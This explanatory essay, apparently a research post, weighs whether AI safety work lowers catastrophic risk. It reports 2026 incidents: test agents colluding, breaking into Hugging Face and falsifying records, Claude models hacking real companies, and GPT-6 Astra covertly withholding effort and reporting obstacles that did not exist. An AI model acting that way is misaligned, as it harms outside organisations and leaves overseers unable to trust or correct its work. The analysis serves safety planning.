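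The percentages measure the "performance gap recovered". The gap is the difference between the weak teacher's score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80 percent, a student that gets 70 percent has recovered half the gap. IFP's report wrongly describes the result as a "97% performance improvement".

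The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The strong model had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the weak one had half a billion, so both were tiny by commercial standards. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000.

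The comparison somewhat favoured the agents. They had the researchers' code for the earlier methods and could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents practise on the final test, so they tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. The better one recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding, about double the human result. The other recovered 75 percent in maths but made coding worse.

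The most relevant result for a budget is a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Wen and colleagues tested one of the agents' methods, which had recovered 78 percent of the gap in small models, but it raised Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the large model knew. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but the 78 percent figure suggests it was not, so a better one may still be untested at that scale.

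### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

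The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untreated model and perfect behaviour it closed. They averaged the benchmarks so that a method got zero unless it improved every one. They also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

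On the hidden benchmark, the agents' leading method beat the untreated model on all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment, but the methods left a lot of bad behaviour in place. In two sycophancy runs with the full set-up, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

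Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers had one attempt and no feedback, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored methods and so probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore say the comparison isn't direct. The costs are easier to compare, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

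Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas, but it studied the creation of benchmarks, whereas Chen's agents were given theirs. AI may be good at finding methods once people have decided what to measure.

Two further tests used larger models. Teams of 12 agents worked for a week on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together. Claude Sonnet 5 then created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

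This comes close to one generation of AI helping to make the next safer. However, the early version already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. The AI's work would also earn no credit in Anthropic's budget, because Anthropic's usual training did better. It would earn credit if it improved on the usual training, or if it saved time that people then used for other safety work.

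None of these experiments measured the risk of catastrophe. The small models could not have seized control, and the benchmarks cover failures common enough to show up in short tests. A catastrophe might come from a capable model that behaves well until it has a real chance of success. Chen and colleagues note that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Closing 29 percent of the gap on sycophancy therefore doesn't justify entering an r of 0.29, or any other particular number.

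### The view that human progress must come first

Some people think AI can't do this job until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Until then, as Carlsmith describes the view, AI labour will remain some mixture of unhelpful and unsafe. In a budget, unhelpful means r is close to zero, and unsafe means the execution hazard is above the break-even level.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further. According to Carlsmith, they think people should not attempt the technical problem of alignment at their present level of intelligence. They favour a global halt to frontier AI development while scientists find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by running copies of human brains on computers. The enhanced people would then work out how to align AI. Carlsmith also quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues,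 who argue that developers would need aligned AI before they could safely use AI to solve alignment.

Carlsmith takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good. An AI that wants power may sabotage safety work while doing other work properly. An AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. Lermen adds in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that human oversight breaks down at scale and that AI will speed up capabilities more than alignment.

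Carlsmith replies that an AI matching the best alignment researchers should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could therefore build the AI researcher too, and it would speed up the rest of the work. If they couldn't, the AI researcher might still help them succeed. This is a good argument against having ordinary humans do all the work, but MIRI's leaders propose using enhanced humans. Carlsmith's objections to that plan are mainly practical. Enhancing humans would probably take a long time and require a long pause in AI development, which he doubts the world will manage. He also doubts that enhanced humans would be safe merely because their motives are human.

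Carlsmith responds to the objection that the plan needs aligned AI from the start by arguing that some research is much easier to check than the rest. Experiments and formal proofs can test a lot of alignment work, and people have a good record of judging ordinary science. A developer could first use AI for the easily checked research, including research on better ways to examine and supervise AI. The results would help people judge more conceptual work, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

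Carlsmith agrees with the claim that a safe superintelligence requires deep understanding first, but he thinks research with testable results can supply much of that understanding, as it did for rockets and nuclear reactors. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because rocket engineers could learn from explosions and try again, which may not be possible after a superintelligence fails.

The experiments by Wen, Chen and their colleagues support Carlsmith's point about checkable work. The agents made progress on problems with clear scores even though nobody had solved alignment. But the experiments offer little evidence about conceptual research or about AI that is trying to deceive its developers.

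Carlsmith calls failure worryingly plausible and thinks holding back on capabilities would remain extremely important even if AI could do alignment research. (In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he discloses that he now works at Anthropic and writes only for himself.) He puts the burden of proof on those who would give up on AI labour before developers have seriously tried to use it. That may be the right research strategy, but a developer with a catastrophe budget needs evidence that a particular task will lower later risk before counting it as a negative entry.

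## The risk of running safety tasks

A safety task can produce the result the developer wanted and still make the whole plan more dangerous if its execution hazard is above the break-even level.

The hazards in the examples so far were invented, but there is some real evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all found that AI models had attacked outside organisations during safety tests.

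### Why safety tasks can be unusually hazardous

Safety tasks can require giving an AI more access and knowledge than a task like translating a contract, which requires only the contract. An AI that looks for security holes needs access to the systems it tests, one that improves a monitoring tool has to learn what the tool misses, and one that does alignment research may need to train models. A misaligned AI could use any of this to escape or avoid detection. Some ordinary tasks, such as maintaining a company's servers, involve similar access, so safety tasks differ from ordinary ones in degree.

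Risk evaluation often also requires switching off safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said it runs its hacking tests without the filters that protect its released models, to measure the most a model can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), such tests are unusually likely to produce dangerous behaviour. They favour models that persist and find creative ways around obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times.

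The subject matter may be dangerous too. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's worry that an AI working on alignment has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI systems fail. An AI with that knowledge would be well prepared to deceive its supervisors. Some people would therefore prefer to give AI narrower scientific work, such as finding ways to make humans more intelligent, which mainly requires biology. Yudkowsky thinks even this would probably be fatal with a smart enough AI, but less dangerous than alignment research.

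Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous topics than narrower science, and counts this in favour of the narrower plans. But he points out that developers already expose frontier models to all these topics by training them on text from the internet. Keeping a model ignorant of psychology and computer security would require a very different kind of training. Safety research would make the model engage with the topics more, but he thinks this added risk is worth taking.

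Carlsmith's reply answers the concern about knowledge well, but it doesn't estimate the added risk, which is the number needed for a budget. It also leaves out access and missing safeguards, which contributed much more visibly to the 2026 incidents than knowledge did.

Carlsmith also reports a more drastic view, held by Yudkowsky and Soares, that doing research at the level of top scientists makes an AI reflect on what it really wants. If its answer differs from what humans want, it may turn against them. On this view, narrower topics and tighter access would help less, because the danger comes from the difficulty of the research. Carlsmith answers that a research field can have a long-term goal without every AI in it having one, because a developer could divide the work into limited tasks with short-term targets.

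### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit a specific software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need, so this was risk evaluation, although the AI was being tested rather than doing the research.

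According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs have no solution that uses the intended flaw. Agents stuck on exercises with no such solution looked for ways to cheat. Once out of their isolation, they set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

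OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked it mainly to learn how to fool a grader. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed this grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have got full marks by handing in the flags.

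The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They copied some private test data to a public page. Agents later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Its security staff noticed the unusual activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

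OpenAI blames four habits: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The evidence for the second habit comes from the test's 898 exercises, which included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI admits that it had not applied its usual safeguards or monitoring to the test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

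Some agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. One agent paused because it doubted that it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

A developer who budgeted a small, independent hazard for each agent would have badly misjudged this test, because each agent that joined made others more likely to join. Agents that can find one another should probably count as one task with a larger hazard.

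### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents involving six runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving one more run, in transcripts that the first review had missed.

The task was much the same each time. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. It was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

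| Model | What it did | Harm | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database | Mostly insisted that it was in a simulation |
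| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other three | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now blames two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness,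 a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might be doing harm, but it was about as likely to carry on. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real reliably stopped it from uploading the software by its original route.

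When Anthropic replayed the run in which the internal model had decided to stop its attack, the model usually continued. The original outcome, which looked like good news in July, may have been luck.

Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. This suggests that hacking tests are more hazardous than most of what Anthropic's models do in training and testing. But Anthropic began the search by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of harm.

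### From an incident rate to a catastrophe probability

These incidents show that the execution hazard of a safety test isn't zero, but the number of incidents isn't enough to calculate the hazard, because even the incident rate is uncertain. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, which is about 1,900 times as high.

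The two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which Claude might have been able to get online, but many of them may have been properly sealed off from the internet, in which case they show little about what Claude would do with an open connection.

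OpenAI's rate is even harder to estimate because OpenAI removed some of the figures on the scale of the test from the investigators' report. About 700 of tens of thousands of agents attacked, which suggests a rate of roughly 1 to 4 percent. Nobody knows how many comparable runs the industry has done, or how many incidents have gone unnoticed. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically.

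Even a perfect incident rate would be only half of the calculation. If every catastrophe begins with an incident of this kind, then:

Execution hazard = P(incident) × P(catastrophe, given an incident)

Nobody has measured the last term. The table combines the two published rates with two illustrative guesses for it.

| Incident rate per run | If 1 incident in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe | If 1 incident in 100 does |
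|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 (Anthropic) | 0.004 microdooms | 0.4 microdooms |
| 8 percent (AISI) | 8 microdooms | 820 microdooms |

The results differ by a factor of almost 200,000. The safety task in the earlier microdoom example removed 50 microdooms of later risk. A security test with that benefit would remove far more risk than it created in three of the four cases, but far less in the fourth.

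The absence of any catastrophe so far puts only a loose limit on the hazard. After n independent, similar runs without a catastrophe, the hazard per run could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 141,006 runs, that is 21 microdooms per run. At that hazard, repeating all the runs would have a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The incidents may also be the wrong kind of event to count. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did work together, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained falsified records of what the agents had done. But these falsifications were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader. An AI that behaves well until it can take over might cause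 fewer visible incidents than a reckless one, so the incident rate could fall while the hazard rises.

Estimating the missing term requires knowing whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate. In a personal essay, Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This describes how far the agents' behaviour has moved, so it should not be entered in a budget as a probability of 50 percent. Cotra also expects that within six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. If that's right, any estimate based on the models of July 2026 will soon be out of date.

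An incident rate also depends heavily on the model and the test conditions, so a developer can't apply a rate measured with one model and set-up to another. OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises, and found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

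### Proof checking and live security testing

The incidents all come from one dangerous kind of safety work, so they are a poor guide to the risk of other kinds. For example, an AI that checks a mathematical proof on a computer with no network connection reads a file, writes a verdict and stops. Unless it breaks out, it can do harm while running only through the text it writes, such as by persuading the reader to give it more access. (A false verdict would be a fault in the output, which is a separate risk.) Reviewing a research paper is similar.

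A live security test is close to the opposite, because the AI has hacking tools and a network, works for hours or days with fewer safeguards, and is told to break into something. The automated alignment experiments by Wen, Chen and their colleagues fall between the two. Their agents ran code and trained small models for days, but nobody asked them to attack anything.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is an example of safety work that seems to need little access. Wijk and colleagues had six days to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model's hacking filters interfered with the work, and OpenAI let the investigators use it without them. The investigators also worried that reading about agents working together against their developer might make the model more inclined to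 do the same. They noticed no lying but weren't confident they would have detected it. This is a practical case of Yudkowsky's worry about dangerous topics, which applies even to tasks that involve only reading.

An AI may also get more access than its developer intends. OpenAI's agents were only supposed to be able to install software packages, and Anthropic thought that its test had no internet connection. After the summer of 2026, a budget that counts no risk from agents inside a sandbox, like the one in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, seems too lenient. A developer should count the chance that the sandbox fails against the budget.

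Developers can make high-access tests less hazardous. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and watch each run as it happens. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured suggests that ordinary product safeguards would help too. But a developer who wants to know the most a model can do has to leave some of those safeguards off. A safer test may therefore be less informative, and its results may do less to reduce later risk.

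Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 200 microdooms of risk lie ahead. If checking a proof carries a hazard of 0.01 microdooms (an illustrative figure), it must remove 0.005 percent of that risk to offset its own hazard. A security test with a hazard of 8 microdooms must remove 4 percent. If the test's hazard is 820 microdooms, it raises total risk even if it makes every later task perfectly safe.

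## When the safety work itself is wrong or sabotaged

A safety task can run without incident and still leave the developer worse off, because people act on what it produces. Staff who trust a faulty monitoring tool will give AI systems more access than they otherwise would. A developer who believes a mistaken evaluation will run tasks it would otherwise have refused. In both cases the output adds risk, so the task's net entry in the budget is positive.

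### How a false assurance raises risk

Suppose the developer of tasks A and B, with hazards of 2 and 4 percent, has refused a third task, C, because its hazard is 10 percent. An AI then evaluates C, in a safety task that itself carries a 1 percent hazard, and wrongly puts C's hazard at 1 percent. The developer adds C to the plan. The chance of getting through everything is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.90, so the total risk is 16.2 percent. If nobody had evaluated C, it would have been 5.92 percent. (The numbers for the lettered tasks are still illustrative.)

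The developer's own budget would show only 7.8 percent because it uses the wrong figure for C. The mistake that raises the risk also hides the increase, so the developer may exceed the limit without noticing.

A flawed output can also do harm when no new tasks are added. If engineers stop reading an agent's logs because a new tool is supposed to check them, and the tool doesn't work, every task already in the plan becomes more dangerous.

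### The 27 percent break-even

The safety task S from the earlier example has a hazard of 1 percent, and its output multiplies the hazards of A and B by 0.6. Suppose the output may be flawed, and a flawed output multiplies those hazards by 1.5 because staff drop other precautions. If the output is flawed, A's hazard rises from 2 to 3 percent and B's from 4 to 6 percent.

| Plan | Chance of getting through | Total risk |
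|---|---|---|
| A, B (no S) | 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.9408 | 5.92% |
| S, A, B with a sound output | 0.99 × 0.988 × 0.976 = 0.9546 | 4.54% |
| S, A, B with a flawed output | 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.94 = 0.9027 | 9.73% |

If q is the probability of a flaw, the chance of getting through the plan with S is (1 − q) × 0.9546 + q × 0.9027. S breaks even when this equals 0.9408:

q = (0.9546 − 0.9408) / (0.9546 − 0.9027) = 0.0138 / 0.0519 ≈ 27%

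A sound output lowers the total risk by 1.38 percentage points and a flawed one raises it by 3.81, so S has to be sound almost three times as often as it is flawed to reduce risk on average. At a 30 percent chance of a flaw, the chance of getting through is 0.7 × 0.9546 + 0.3 × 0.9027 = 0.9391. The total risk is then 6.09 percent, which is higher than without S, so the developer should skip it.

A perfect check would change that decision. When the check finds a flaw, the developer discards the output and faces the original hazards of A and B, having already taken the 1 percent risk of S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.9314. At a 30 percent chance of a flaw, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.9546 + 0.3 × 0.9314 = 0.9477, a total risk of 5.23 percent. With a perfect check, S would be worth running up to a flaw probability of about 60 percent.

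The check is worth 0.86 percentage points here, but if a possibly misaligned AI does it, the check is another task with its own execution hazard. If that hazard is above about 0.7 percent, the developer would do better to skip both S and the check.

### Honest errors and work shaped to please

The cause of a flaw doesn't change the break-even figure, but it does change the chance of catching the flaw. An AI may make an honest error, produce work that scores well but is otherwise no good, withhold effort without telling anyone, or sabotage the work.

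More checking works best against honest errors. A second reviewer will often notice a slip the first one missed, and someone can rerun an experiment. Checking fails when all the reviewers share the same mistake. For example, ten copies of one model are unlikely to catch a misconception they all learned in training.

Evidence from outside AI safety gives some idea of how often AI research goes wrong. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The systems wrote 135 papers, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity. Most of the failures involved reporting work that the system hadn't done. Some papers contained figures that contradicted the system's logs, and in 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without saying so.

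The 84 percent failure rate is a rough estimate. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, also judged the papers, and it gave itself the best results, with 11 clean papers. Human scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. A paper with an integrity failure can also still reach a correct conclusion, and even a wrong conclusion may not be dangerous. But comparing the papers with the logs exposed many problems that someone reading only the finished papers would have missed.

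A system that reports work it hasn't done may be confused, or it may have learned that such reports score well, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. The difference matters because if training rewarded the system for passing a particular check, repeating that check will mostly confirm that the system can pass it. A check the system hasn't trained against is more useful, which is why Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their automated researchers.

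Estimates of how often models cheat vary a lot, evidently depending on which temptations the testers choose. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the startup Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 across 25 scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 was the most honest model at 11 percent and Grok the least honest at 78 percent.

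Even the low rates matter for long projects. If a safety task offers 20 independent chances to cheat (an illustrative number), a rate of 0.8 percent gives a 15 percent chance that the AI cheats at least once, which is below the break-even point for S. A rate of 4.1 percent gives a 57 percent chance, which is well above it. Many instances of cheating would be too minor to make the output harmful, so these chances are closer to upper limits on q than to estimates of it.

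### Withheld effort in GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was strangely bad at safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by AI models, was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model. OpenAI published its findings in November, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

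OpenAI tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the variable names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on hidden scoring lists when the task looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, showed almost no gap.

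OpenAI then checked how visible the problem was. The gap fell from 6 points to 5 when it excluded the runs in which Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 when it also excluded those in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to hold back. Excluding every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced the gap to 0.75 points.

The same thing happened in daily work. OpenAI found that Astra explicitly decided to withhold help secretly in 0.25 percent of employees' safety requests and 0.11 percent of their capabilities requests. In one case, Astra left a bug in place because fixing it would have helped an experiment that trained a model to get past monitoring. In others, it dropped some of the test cases from a safety evaluation and didn't mention it. Most of the gap in the coding test came without any stated decision, so the true rate for safety requests is probably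 higher than 0.25 percent.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggests that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits this explanation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted in the same post, replies that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

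Both seem right. Astra's motive may well have been harmless, but a developer who relies on its work is misled either way. The behaviour may have come from training that rewarded the wrong thing. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI found that one of the automatic graders gave relatively favourable marks to secret underperformance, though it couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

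The effect of withheld effort on a budget depends on the task. Suppose S is a repair job and its benefit shrinks in proportion to the items that Astra left undone. S would then remove 25 percent of each later hazard instead of 40. The total risk would be 5.41 percent, and the net entry would be −0.51 points instead of −1.38, which is still a reduction, though a disappointing one. The effect is much worse if S is a safety evaluation. An AI that quietly drops the difficult test cases makes the evaluated system look safer than it is, and this is how a developer comes to accept a task like C.

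Checking the finished work more carefully doesn't help much here, because everything in it may be correct. A reviewer can confirm a flaw that an AI reports, but can't easily confirm that it reported every flaw it found. OpenAI found the problem by comparing Astra with another model and with itself on matched tasks. That works only if the other model isn't holding back in the same way. In Astra's system card, quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI conceded that it probably couldn't catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly.

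### Why the 27 percent figure is too generous for sabotage

The break-even calculation assumed that flaws are independent of how dangerous A and B are. That assumption fails under sabotage, because the system that sabotages S also makes the later tasks dangerous.

In the earlier case, the AI has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. A misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in A and a 40 percent chance in B, while an aligned AI does both tasks safely. The total risk without S is 5.2 percent. Suppose the same AI does S first and sabotages it whenever it is misaligned. S is then sound 90 percent of the time, which appears to meet the 73 percent requirement comfortably.

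S nevertheless raises the total risk from 5.2 to 7.2 percent, even before counting the hazard of S itself. When the AI is aligned, its good work doesn't reduce the risk, because there was none. When it is misaligned, its sabotaged work raises the hazards of A and B to 30 and 60 percent, so the chance of getting through both falls from 48 to 28 percent.

Safety work by a possibly misaligned AI can still be worthwhile in other circumstances. The later tasks might use a different system, such as a more capable successor that could be misaligned even if the present one isn't. The work might protect against thieves rather than against the AI. Or the developer might check the output so well that even a misaligned AI has to do the work properly. A developer who knows only an average flaw rate can't tell which of these situations applies.

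### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging research by its content (output-focused evaluation) and judging it by what produced it, including the system, its training and its behaviour on other tasks (process-focused evaluation). For example, a physicist can check the equations in a string theory textbook, but most other people can only ask whether the professors who wrote it are competent and honest.

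Real evaluations nearly always mix the two. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. That kind of evidence is harder to get about an AI, so the same paper needs a stricter review if an AI wrote it.

A developer can strengthen the review of outputs by splitting a hard evaluation into small parts, having AI systems argue about it in front of a judge, or training an AI to imitate an expensive review process. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques work at every level of difficulty. A large team of average crowd workers would probably fail to evaluate a new result in string theory, even with the work divided up and AI systems debating it. But he points out that the immediate task is to judge research at the level of top human experts, which should be easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

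Lermen (2026) objects in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that the volume of AI output alone would overwhelm human reviewers. Ten thousand agents that each write 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers can read about 100 million words a day, so they would see roughly one part in 10,000. AI would have to summarise the rest, and the summaries would need checking too. Much of the text would be routine, so people wouldn't need to read it all, but they would need a reliable way to pick the parts that matter. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking after the first few results turn out fine. The check in the budget may therefore become poor within a year of the developer measuring it as good.

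Process-focused evaluation uses tasks where people can check an AI's output to predict how it will behave where they can't. The evidence comes from behavioural tests and from research on the model's internal workings. A scheming AI could behave well in the tests, and perhaps also manipulate its internal states. Carlsmith concludes that if developers use scheming AI for safety research at all, their checks on its output have to be strong enough by themselves. He thinks the idea should scare people, that they should look for another plan first, and that any such use should be temporary.

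The process evidence for some models may be getting weaker. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at getting past monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, an omission that a review of the output tends to miss.

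### Empirical and conceptual research

How well the output check works depends on the type of research. Carlsmith describes three types, according to how people can evaluate them:

- In "number go up" work, a clear score measures progress, such as how often a model deceives users in a test.
- In empirical research, people have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments.
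- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle the matter in time. Philosophy and forecasting are examples, and experts in them often disagree for decades.

Whether research counts as "conceptual" depends on how it can be checked, and has little to do with how abstract its ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual research in this sense, because it made predictions that physicists could test.

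Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies face similar evaluation problems when they automate other research, which gives them commercial reasons to solve them. But the solutions could come too late for safety work, and mistakes in other research may do less harm.

A developer has to rely partly on conceptual argument to estimate the risk reduction it enters in a catastrophe budget, because no experiment it could safely run measures how much a method lowers the chance of losing control of a future model. Carlsmith makes a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Somebody has to combine many different results into one judgement of risk, with no known correct answer to check it against.

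### TASTE and TasteVal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge safety research before anyone has done it. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The proposals are for experiments, but choosing between them is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, because no results exist yet.

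Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions mostly derived from 93 proposals by human researchers. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

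The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. They think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

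The human figure of 77 percent is also less reliable than it appears, because it covers only the clearest cases, after experts had discussed them. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. The labels are opinions about which proposal is better, and nobody carried out the research to see who was right.

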